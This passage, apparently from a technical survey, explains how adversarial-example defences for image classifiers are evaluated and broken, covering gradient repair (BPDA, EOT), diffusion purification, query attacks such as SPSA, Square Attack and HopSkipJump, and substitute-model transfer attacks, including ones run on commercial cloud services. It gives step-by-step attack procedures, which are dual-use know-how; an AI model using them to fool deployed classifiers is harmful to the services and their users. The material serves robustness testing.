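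| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that look adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces improbable pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, half the usual ε | 15% |

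The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of them completely broken and Defense-GAN partly broken. They could not refute the claims for the last two, both forms of adversarial training, though the claim for cascade training was modest.

Some designers had combined their methods with adversarial training, which made the methods look better than they were. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The designers had generated the training examples with their own weak attack, so the network had never learned to resist a stronger one. PixelDefend added nothing to a network that already had adversarial training.

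Nine papers from one year can't give a reliable rate for the whole field. The count of seven is also slightly high, because it includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues didn't need a new attack against it, since it already failed to detect high-confidence adversarial examples. Still, the papers had passed review at a major conference, and most of the designers had tried to attack their own work.

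### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues broke these defences with white-box attacks, mostly by giving PGD a better gradient. For shattered gradients they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the picture through the real defence, and swaps the troublesome step for a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. Many defences first process the picture with some function g that changes it very little, and then classify the result with an ordinary network f. The simplest stand-in treats g as if it did nothing:

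$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

For Goodfellow's staircase, this means rounding the pixels as usual, then computing the gradient as if the rounded values changed one for one with the originals. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

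For random defences they used expectation over transformation, or EOT, which replaces the gradient for one random choice with an average over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Here t is one random transformation and T is the distribution the defence draws it from. Ten samples per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

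Reparameterisation deals with long cleaning procedures. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of over pixels. The gradient no longer has to pass through g. This method failed against Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect search for the closest picture would have left these unchanged, but the defence's search is imperfect and altered some of them. The researchers then used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of pictures.

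All of these repairs require knowledge of how the defence works, as well as the model's weights. For BPDA, the tester has to know which step blocks the gradient and find a smooth function that approximates that step. For EOT, the tester has to know the distribution of the random choices, and for reparameterisation, how to describe the images that the cleaning step won't change. A tester who gets any of this wrong may see the attack fail and mistake the failure for robustness. A query attack doesn't require this diagnosis, because it works from the model's answers and never computes a gradient through the defence. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a query attack. It reduced the accuracy of Atzmon's network to 47.99% without any correction for the large logits.

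### Diffusion-based purification

More recent defences clean pictures with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, the best known, adds random noise to a picture to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with the diffusion model and classifies the result. The added noise makes the defence random, and the repeated denoising steps make it very deep.

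The simplest form of BPDA treats the cleaning step as if it did nothing, which is a poor approximation for diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the effects of several cleaning methods on unaltered pictures. JPEG compression and blurring barely changed them, so the approximation is fair for those methods, but diffusion models changed them considerably.

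Diffusion-based defences have an exact gradient, but the obvious way of computing it needs too much memory because the program must store every denoising step, so early evaluations approximated it. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only part of the computation and redoing the rest when needed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT) and found both DiffPure and the related defence GDMP less robust than their designers had claimed.

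*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found mistakes in all the earlier checkpointing programs it examined. Rounding could make the denoising steps run at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Some programs didn't reuse the same random noise in both passes. Most tests averaged over too few noise samples. GDMP steers its denoising by comparing the result with the original picture, but the programs left this path from input to output out of the gradient.

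Kassis and colleagues first corrected the gradients and kept the usual test, which purifies the final picture once. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy fell from the 62.11% of an earlier study to 48.05%, and GDMP's from 24.53% to 19.53%. They used 256 test pictures, so each figure is uncertain by two or three points. DiffPure's drop is clearly larger than that, but GDMP's is less certain.

A stricter test purifies each picture ten times and counts it as broken if any of the ten gets the wrong label. Under this test, an existing attack called DiffAttack had left DiffPure with 33.79% accuracy. The same attack with corrected gradients left 15.63%. The old figures contained a clue that something was wrong. An attack with supposedly exact gradients had left 36.91%, but Kassis and colleagues got 32.81% with BPDA, which ought to be cruder. (The two attacks also differed in other ways, so this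 is only a hint.)

The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The whole gradient therefore runs through the guidance, which the original evaluation had not differentiated properly. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, and Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%. The corrected gradient doesn't explain all of that drop, because they also made the test stricter, counting a picture as broken if any of 128 purifications failed. When the 128 purifications instead voted on the label, accuracy was 25.78%. At most half of the purifications can be right when the vote is wrong, so accuracy with a single purification can't have averaged more than about 63%. The stricter test therefore can't account for the whole drop from 92.67% either.

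Researchers disagree about whether these defences need specially designed attacks. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that EOT fails here because it averages gradients that point in different directions for different purifications, and they designed an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with their own gradients and found little benefit. When predictions were decided by a vote over ten purifications, it beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by three pictures out of 256. On GDMP it did clearly worse, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack. If they are right, much of the apparent difficulty with averaging came from a programming error.

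Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% or less, even with voting. The attack limits how different the picture looks, not how far each pixel moves, so its success doesn't refute claims of robustness at ε = 8/255. *TARO* (2026) presents a newer diffusion defence that holds up much better against this attack. But that test averaged over 20 noise samples, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on the same dataset and had criticised earlier work for using too few.

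## Attacks that only query the model

A query attack can work even when a model's gradient is masked, because it uses only the model's outputs. But the attacker still needs a rule for choosing the next picture to send, and every rule relies on assumptions about how the outputs change. When those assumptions fail, a query attack can be much weaker than PGD.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

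An attacker who sees class scores can estimate the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel value. They query the model once with the value raised by a small amount δ and once with it lowered by δ from the original, then divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which Pin-Yu Chen and co-authors introduced in 2017, does this for one pixel value at a time. Estimating the whole gradient would take 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 300,000 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so ZOO updates the picture after estimating only some of the slopes.

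SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the pixel values at once. James Spall published it as a general optimisation method in 1992, and Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack. Their loss J is the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It becomes negative when the model gets the picture wrong, so the attacker tries to lower it. Each step goes as follows:

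1. Draw n random directions v₁ to vₙ, in which every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the model on both sides of the current picture x and compute

$$g_i = \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i$$

3. Average the n estimates, move x a small step against the average, and project the result back to within ε of the original picture.

For example, the function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2). With δ = 0.1, f rises by 0.5 in the direction (1, −1) and falls by 0.5 in the opposite direction. Dividing the difference of 1.0 by 0.2 gives 5, and multiplying by the direction gives the estimate (5, −5). In the direction (1, 1), f rises and falls by only 0.1, so the estimate is (1, 1). Both estimates are inaccurate, but their average is the true gradient, (3, −2).

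The first estimate gives 5 for a true slope of 3 because the slope of the other variable contributes an error of +2. In the second estimate it contributes −2, so the errors cancel when the two are averaged. In a CIFAR-10 picture, 3,071 other values contribute errors to every entry. If all the slopes are about equally steep, the error in a single estimate is typically 55 times the slope itself. Averaging over 8,192 directions, as Uesato and colleagues did, reduces it to about 0.6 times the slope. They allowed up to 100 steps per picture, or as many as 1.6 million queries at two per direction, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

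A third method, NES (natural evolution strategies), works much like SPSA but draws its random directions from a normal distribution. Uesato and colleagues compared all three on an undefended ImageNet network with 75% accuracy, using 100 pictures and ε = 2/255. With 256 estimates per step, accuracy fell to 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192, it fell to 0%, 0% and 10%. The comparison is a little unfair to ZOO, because it left out the shortcuts that ZOO originally used on large pictures. Even so, a test using only this version of ZOO with 256 estimates per step would have made an undefended network look almost unaffected by attack.

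### What an estimated gradient gets past

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues also broke. The first compresses each photograph as a JPEG before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with adversarial examples made on the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that kind of test on ImageNet at ε = 2/255, accuracy was 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. In their tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the second defence, PixelDefend, had 75% accuracy against examples made on the undefended network and about 10% against SPSA.

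Athalye and colleagues had reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with a white-box attack that needed a stand-in for the cleaning step. SPSA reduced it to about the same figure without one. The comparison is rough because Uesato and colleagues used their own version of PixelDefend and attacked only 100 pictures. They attacked so few because every query runs the whole cleaning procedure, and they warned that a longer search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

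A measured slope can be useful where the exact one is zero, as with Goodfellow's staircase, which rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. With δ = 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, each probe moves the value by about two and a half levels. From a value exactly on a level, the upward probe ends three levels higher after rounding, and the downward probe ends two levels lower. The difference is 5/255, which makes the measured slope 0.98. Without the rounding it would be 1. The size of δ matters because, from most starting points, a probe far smaller than one level would produce no change. SPSA also avoids PixelDefend's vanishing gradient, since it only compares final scores.

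Other kinds of masking also defeat estimated gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out two of them. Some training methods surround each picture with a flat region that has sharp edges, and if the region is wider than the probe, both queries return the same score. Randomness inside the model also does great damage, because the attacker divides a small difference by a small number. At δ = 0.01, a random error in each score becomes an error about 70 times as large in the slope. (More directions reduce this, at a price in queries.)

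Large logits are a third problem if the model returns probabilities, because the top probability can round to exactly 1 and stay there when the attacker changes the input slightly. If the model returns the logits themselves, the attacker can still measure the slope.

Estimating the gradient works less well than computing it when the gradient is sound. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

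### Square Attack and random search

One can also do without slopes altogether. In random search, the attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the loss goes down and otherwise undoes it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found a kind of random change that works remarkably well on images. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack runs like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
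2. Pick a square of the current size at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set every value in the square to the original value plus or minus ε, staying within the range of valid pixel values.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise restore what was there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model gets the picture wrong or the queries run out.

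The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On an ImageNet photograph, each of the first squares is 50 pixels wide and covers 5% of the picture. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and the last squares are 3 pixels wide. The attacker makes coarse changes first and finer ones later, much as an engineer reduces the step size in ordinary optimisation.

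Under an ℓ∞ limit, successful adversarial examples usually have nearly every pixel value at one of the two extremes allowed, so the search only considers those. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter over the picture. If the filter is 3-by-3 and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square has room for 16 complete filter positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle for 14 and a 3-by-12 strip for 10, while scattered pixels rarely fill even one.

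Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately on an undefended ImageNet network, with 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.05. Every version eventually fooled the network on every picture it had classified correctly, but the number of queries varied a lot:

| Changed pixels | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
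| Scattered | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from changing connected blocks of pixels in one direction. The stripes help mainly with easy pictures, where they more than halve the median number of queries. On another undefended network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures.

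Square Attack is less sensitive than SPSA to small-scale features of the loss, because it changes pixel values by up to 2ε at a time and doesn't divide by a small δ. A zero gradient, or one that points the wrong way, has no effect on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a defence called post-averaging, which averages a network's predictions over random points around the picture. At ε = 8/255, the defence had 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 15.8% under Square Attack. On ImageNet the figures were 76.1% and 0.4%.

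Square Attack needs scores that respond to its changes. If the model returns a probability of exactly 1 whatever the attacker does, no square ever lowers the loss. Randomness in the model's answers can also interfere, since one lucky answer may give a loss so low that the attack then rejects real improvements. There is also no proof that the attack will succeed in the form people use. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved a convergence result for a variant with a random sign for every value, but the proof doesn't carry over to squares of uniform sign. For example, if the gradient's signs alternate like a checkerboard, the effects of a uniform 2-by-2 square can cancel exactly.

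The choice of loss also matters. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), the margin loss implicitly tracks the nearest wrong class, and the search starts to drift if cross-entropy replaces it. But when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss worked worse, probably because the strongest competing class kept changing and successive squares undid each other's changes. They therefore used cross-entropy for these attacks.

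### When black-box attacks are the weak ones

The clearest evidence that a black-box attack can be weak comes from tests on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an ℓ2 limit instead, where PGD was known to suffer from gradient masking. They allowed each query attack 10,000 queries per picture.

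| Attack | Accuracy at ℓ2 limit 2.0 | At 2.5 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter (black-box) | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA (black-box) | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits (black-box) | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Suppose a tester suspects gradient masking and runs SignHunter and SimBA as a check. At a limit of 2.5, both do worse than PGD, so the tester concludes that the gradient isn't masked and reports 36.0%. The true figure is at most 2.4%. Adding Bandits would mislead the tester further, because it leaves 32.4%, and at a limit of 3.0 its result is within 0.2 points of PGD's. Two attacks that work in different ways would then appear to confirm the same wrong result.

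SignHunter fails here because it changes every pixel by the same amount. It was designed for ℓ∞ limits and searches only for the best combination of plus and minus signs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so spreading an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 evenly over them changes each by 2.5/28, or about 0.09. The network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3, more than three times as large, so SignHunter searched only where the network was strongest. Under that ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, SignHunter left 91.47% accuracy and Square Attack 88.25%, a much smaller gap than under the ℓ2 limit.

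SimBA fails because it can't undo early steps that turn out to be poor choices. It goes through a list of perpendicular directions (single pixels, in this test), tries a fixed step up or down in each, and keeps any step that makes the correct class less probable. Here the step was 0.5, so about 25 accepted steps reach the limit of 2.5.

The ℓ2 version of Square Attack avoids both problems. It picks two square windows and erases the changes in one, which lets it make larger changes in the other without exceeding the ℓ2 limit. It can therefore change a few pixels by far more than the 0.3 that the network was trained to resist, and keep moving those changes to more effective places.

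Bandits estimates gradients as NES does, but assumes that gradients are similar across neighbouring pixels and successive steps. This makes it the strongest of the three competing attacks at the larger limits, though it is still much weaker than the attack they are compared with.

The designers of the winning attack ran this comparison, which is a reason for a little caution. But they searched for the best settings for both Bandits and SimBA on this network, and SignHunter has no settings to tune.

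Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern on two defences proposed by Harini Kannan and colleagues in 2018. Clean logit pairing penalises a network during training for giving different logits to different pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Earlier work had broken both with PGD, but needed up to 10,000 runs from different random starting points. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack a single run of 20,000 queries.

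| Defence | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

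Bandits is clearly stronger than SignHunter on the MNIST networks but clearly weaker on the CIFAR-10 networks, so nobody could have used the MNIST results to choose between them for CIFAR-10. Square Attack comes close to many runs of PGD (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10) in most cases, but does better only once.

Square Attack also has weaknesses. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to force particular wrong labels on an ImageNet network under an ℓ2 limit, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that Square Attack's performance varies considerably between network designs and datasets.

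A bug in the code can also weaken an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the public program for Bandits skipped a scaling step when it selected the pictures to attack, so it chose them using a network's answers to wrongly scaled input. After they fixed this, Bandits had a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. In a small comparison on three undefended ImageNet networks, *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) measured failure rates of 6.5% to 13.2% for NES and at most 0.5% for Square Attack. Testing with NES alone would have overstated these networks' robustness.

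### Attacks that use only the label

If the model returns only a label, such as "cat", most random changes to the image leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting with an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. The attacker then gradually makes it more like the original while keeping it misclassified.

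At each step, the attacker moves in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original picture, and checks whether the label is still wrong. If it is, they move slightly closer to the original and check again. If either check fails, they go back. Repeating this produces a random walk along the decision boundary, the surface that separates the correct label from the others.

The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways moves according to how often they succeed. Very close up, the boundary looks flat, so about half of random moves end on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the moves are too large for the boundary's shape, and the attacker shortens them.

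The Boundary Attack isn't affected by changes to the scores that keep the labels the same, such as multiplying all the logits by 100. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. As a side effect, distillation makes the logits very large at test time, and it had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples for the distilled networks. Their typical distance from the original image, converted from the squared distances reported, was about 8% larger than for ordinary networks on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also expected label-only attacks to cope better with randomness, but distillation was the only published defence they tested.

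The Boundary Attack throws away a lot of information. When a sideways move fails, the attacker has learned something about which way the boundary lies, but simply goes back. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. Write φ = +1 if the model gets a picture wrong and φ = −1 if it gets it right. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length one, and computes

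$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

The attack averages the directions, adding those that lead to a wrong label and subtracting those that lead back to the right label. For small δ, the average points in the same direction as the gradient, straight across the boundary.

In the earlier example, suppose the model is wrong wherever 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive, and the attacker starts from (0, 0), on the boundary. The directions (1, −1) and (1, 1) both lead to positive values, so both count as +1, although the first raises the function five times as fast. Their average is (1, 0), 34 degrees away from the true direction (3, −2). With scores, the same two directions gave the exact answer. Using many directions spread evenly around the circle would correct the error, so the attacker makes up for the missing scores with more queries.

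HopSkipJump repeats three operations. First, it runs a binary search between the current picture and the original to find a point on the decision boundary. It then estimates a direction by averaging random perturbations of that point, each weighted by the model's ±1 answer, using 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones. Finally, it takes a step in that direction, halving the step's length until the model gets the new picture wrong.

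Another group of attacks searches for the direction in which the distance from the original picture to the nearest wrong label is shortest. The attacker can measure this distance along any direction. Opt, an early attack of this kind, estimates how the distance changes as the direction changes. RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu published in 2020, makes no such estimate. It considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, and flips the signs for whole blocks of pixels, starting with large blocks and moving on to smaller ones. To test a flip, the attacker queries the model once, at the current best distance along the new direction. If the picture there is still misclassified, the boundary must be closer in the new direction, and a binary search finds the new distance. Otherwise the attacker undoes the flip.

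### Why hiding the scores is not enough

Returning only labels as a defence removes no adversarial examples, because whether a picture is adversarial depends only on the label the model gives it. The attacker can also use labels to compute a substitute for the hidden scores. Ten steps of binary search locate the boundary along a line to within about a thousandth of the starting distance, and the distance to the boundary can then be used as a score.

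Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brand names and one that recognises celebrities. The attack used only the top name each model returned, and it fooled each model on several pictures. The models were harder to fool than ordinary ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

Hiding the scores does make attacks more expensive. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries before the Boundary Attack settled on its final picture for one ImageNet network. At the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, that would take about 11 hours per picture. Changes become hard to see long before that point, though, and HopSkipJump is much faster. Chen and colleagues measured the typical (median) ℓ2 distance of the adversarial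 examples found for an undefended CIFAR-10 network:

| Queries per picture | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

After 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's typical adversarial example is still more than four times as far from the original picture as the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows. A tester who stopped there would report that this undefended network had kept more than half of its accuracy. With the same number of queries, HopSkipJump would find adversarial examples within the limit for most of the pictures.

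Label-only attacks differ more against defended models than against undefended ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and tried some of them on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks and on a defence that adds random noise to each query. Opt and a successor, Sign-OPT, often failed to fool the defended models even once. Several attacks that estimate gradients from labels succeeded on around 40% of pictures. RayS and another random-search attack, SFA, succeeded on more than 70%.

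### The leading query attacks in 2025 and 2026

According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), label-only attacks still need thousands of queries to produce an adversarial example, while the best score-based attacks need only dozens. The paper still describes Square Attack as very powerful. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also treats score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones.

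Zheng and colleagues ranked attacks published up to 2023, placing MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA first among label-only ones. Both also use a substitute model to guess good directions, so they need more than queries. MCG's success rate fell by only 10 to 15 percentage points when the researchers added defences. Among attacks that search at random without a substitute model, Square Attack ranked first for score-based attacks and RayS for label-only ones. Most attacks needed more queries or failed more often on two newer network designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, than on older convolutional networks.

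*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) both name CGBA, a later label-only attack, as the state of the art. CGBA estimates which way the boundary faces, roughly as HopSkipJump does, and then searches for a closer point within a two-dimensional slice of the space of pictures. Three recent papers build on attacks that search over directions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search with acceleration techniques from optimisation, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds guidance from substitute models, and *GuidedRay* (2026) adapts the search to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

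Most of these comparisons favour attacks that are fast on undefended networks, which may not be the strongest against a defence. Zheng and colleagues rank SignHunter first among the score-based attacks that estimate gradients, but it was the weakest attack of all on the MNIST network with masked gradients.

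## Attacks built on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't compute the target's gradient runs a white-box attack such as PGD on a substitute model whose weights they have, then tries the altered pictures on the target. The search doesn't use the target's gradient, so masking that gradient doesn't stop the attack. But the search finds weaknesses in the substitute, which the target may not share.

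### Why adversarial examples carry over

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even when the two have different designs and training data. FGSM illustrates a possible reason, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If two networks had the same gradient signs on a picture, FGSM would make the same changes for both.

The signs don't have to match everywhere. In the earlier weighted-sum example, moving all 3,072 values in the right direction shifted the score by about 96 times the average weight size, compared with about 2 times for random directions. If a substitute gets only 55% of the directions right, the right moves outnumber the wrong ones by 10% of all the values. The score then shifts by nearly 10 times the average weight size, about five times as far as random changes would move it.

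Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by comparing the gradient signs of a substitute and its target on 10,000 MNIST digits. Random signs would agree about half the time at each pixel. The two networks agreed more often than that in the middle of the picture, where the digits are, and agreement grew as the substitute trained. Substitutes whose adversarial examples transferred badly also agreed with the target at fewer pixels. This is only a correlation on a simple dataset, but *RobustBlack* reports something similar for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the networks had very different designs.

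### Where the substitute comes from

The easiest way to get a substitute is to download one, since many trained image classifiers are public. If a defence adds a cleaning step to a known classifier, the classifier without that step is an obvious choice. An attacker can also train a substitute on the target's training data or similar data, but this may take tens of thousands of labelled images.

Papernot and colleagues found a way to do it with very few. The attacker makes up most of the training inputs and lets the target label them:

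1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of every input in the set.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each input, create a new one a short distance away and add it to the set.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The new inputs in step 4 come from the substitute's gradient:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \big\} \cup S_\rho$$

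Here S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, O(x) is the target's label for x, F_{O(x)} is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The substitute needs class boundaries in roughly the same places as the target's, but it doesn't have to be accurate. The method looks for these boundaries along directions in which the output changes quickly. When the team added random noise to the inputs instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

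To test the attack on a model they couldn't inspect, Papernot and colleagues had an online service called MetaMind train a digit classifier. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and extended the set to 6,400 inputs. A substitute trained on these inputs recognised only 67% of MNIST digits, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images they made from it with FGSM at ε = 0.3. When they started from 150 MNIST test digits instead, the figure rose to 84.2%.

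They repeated the attack on digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google. The substitute was either a neural network or a much simpler logistic regression model. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
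| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

The set doubles in each round, so 100 starting digits require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. After the third round, the refined method extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round, which cuts the six-round total to 2,000. It also periodically reverses the direction of the steps. Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute did so well against it after only 800 queries.

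The attacker needs these queries only once, to build the substitute. The attacker can then alter any number of pictures without querying the target again, whereas a label-only query attack needs new queries for each picture. The targets were easy, though, since they were undefended digit classifiers from 2016. A change of 0.3 per pixel is also large, although people can still read the digits.

### How a transfer test gets round gradient masking

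Papernot and colleagues also tried their attack on defensive distillation, the defence that makes a network's logits very large. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a distilled network, but when they ran it on a substitute trained from that network's labels, the pictures fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tried. The substitute had learned the target's boundaries but not its large logits, so it had a usable gradient.

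A digit network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 was also easier to attack through a substitute. At an attack limit of 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 10.1% of pictures when run on the network itself and on 38.5% when run on a substitute. The attacker with less information succeeded almost four times as often, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

The team then trained a network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. At the same attack limit, both attacks succeeded on only about 1% of pictures, and the researchers concluded that robustness to larger changes stops the black-box attack. That conclusion now looks doubtful because they used FGSM for both attacks, and a network trained this way may still have no resistance to PGD.

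According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers later used Papernot and colleagues' attack to show that their own defences were robust in a black-box setting. A defence that fails such a test has adversarial examples, whatever its gradient looks like, but one that passes may do so only because it differs from the substitute.

### The 2017 competition

The clearest example comes from a competition at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams submitted defences, and other teams attacked them without access to the models or knowledge of which defence they faced. The winner was the high-level guided denoiser, designed by Fangzhou Liao and co-authors. It passes each picture through a denoising network and then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The network is trained to remove adversarial changes so that the classifier's logits match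 those for the unaltered picture. The defence did well against more than 100 attacks.

Its designers also ran what they called a white-box test, but they generated the adversarial examples using the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues repeated this transfer test on ImageNet at ε = 2/255, and the defence kept 75% accuracy, nearly the same as on unaltered images. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

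This second attack was white-box and used the weights of the whole system, which nobody in the competition had, so it doesn't show that the denoiser's win was undeserved. But it shows that the transfer test gave no evidence about whether adversarial examples existed. The attack didn't have to overcome gradient masking, because the denoiser is an ordinary network with a usable gradient. The designers had attacked the bare classifier instead of the full system they were defending. The denoiser had also learned to remove adversarial changes, so changes aimed at the bare classifier were probably among the easiest for it to undo.

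Uesato and colleagues point out that Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had already tried a similar cleaning network on MNIST in 2014. It helped against attackers who didn't know about it, but an attacker who had all the weights could fool the combined system more easily than the classifier alone.

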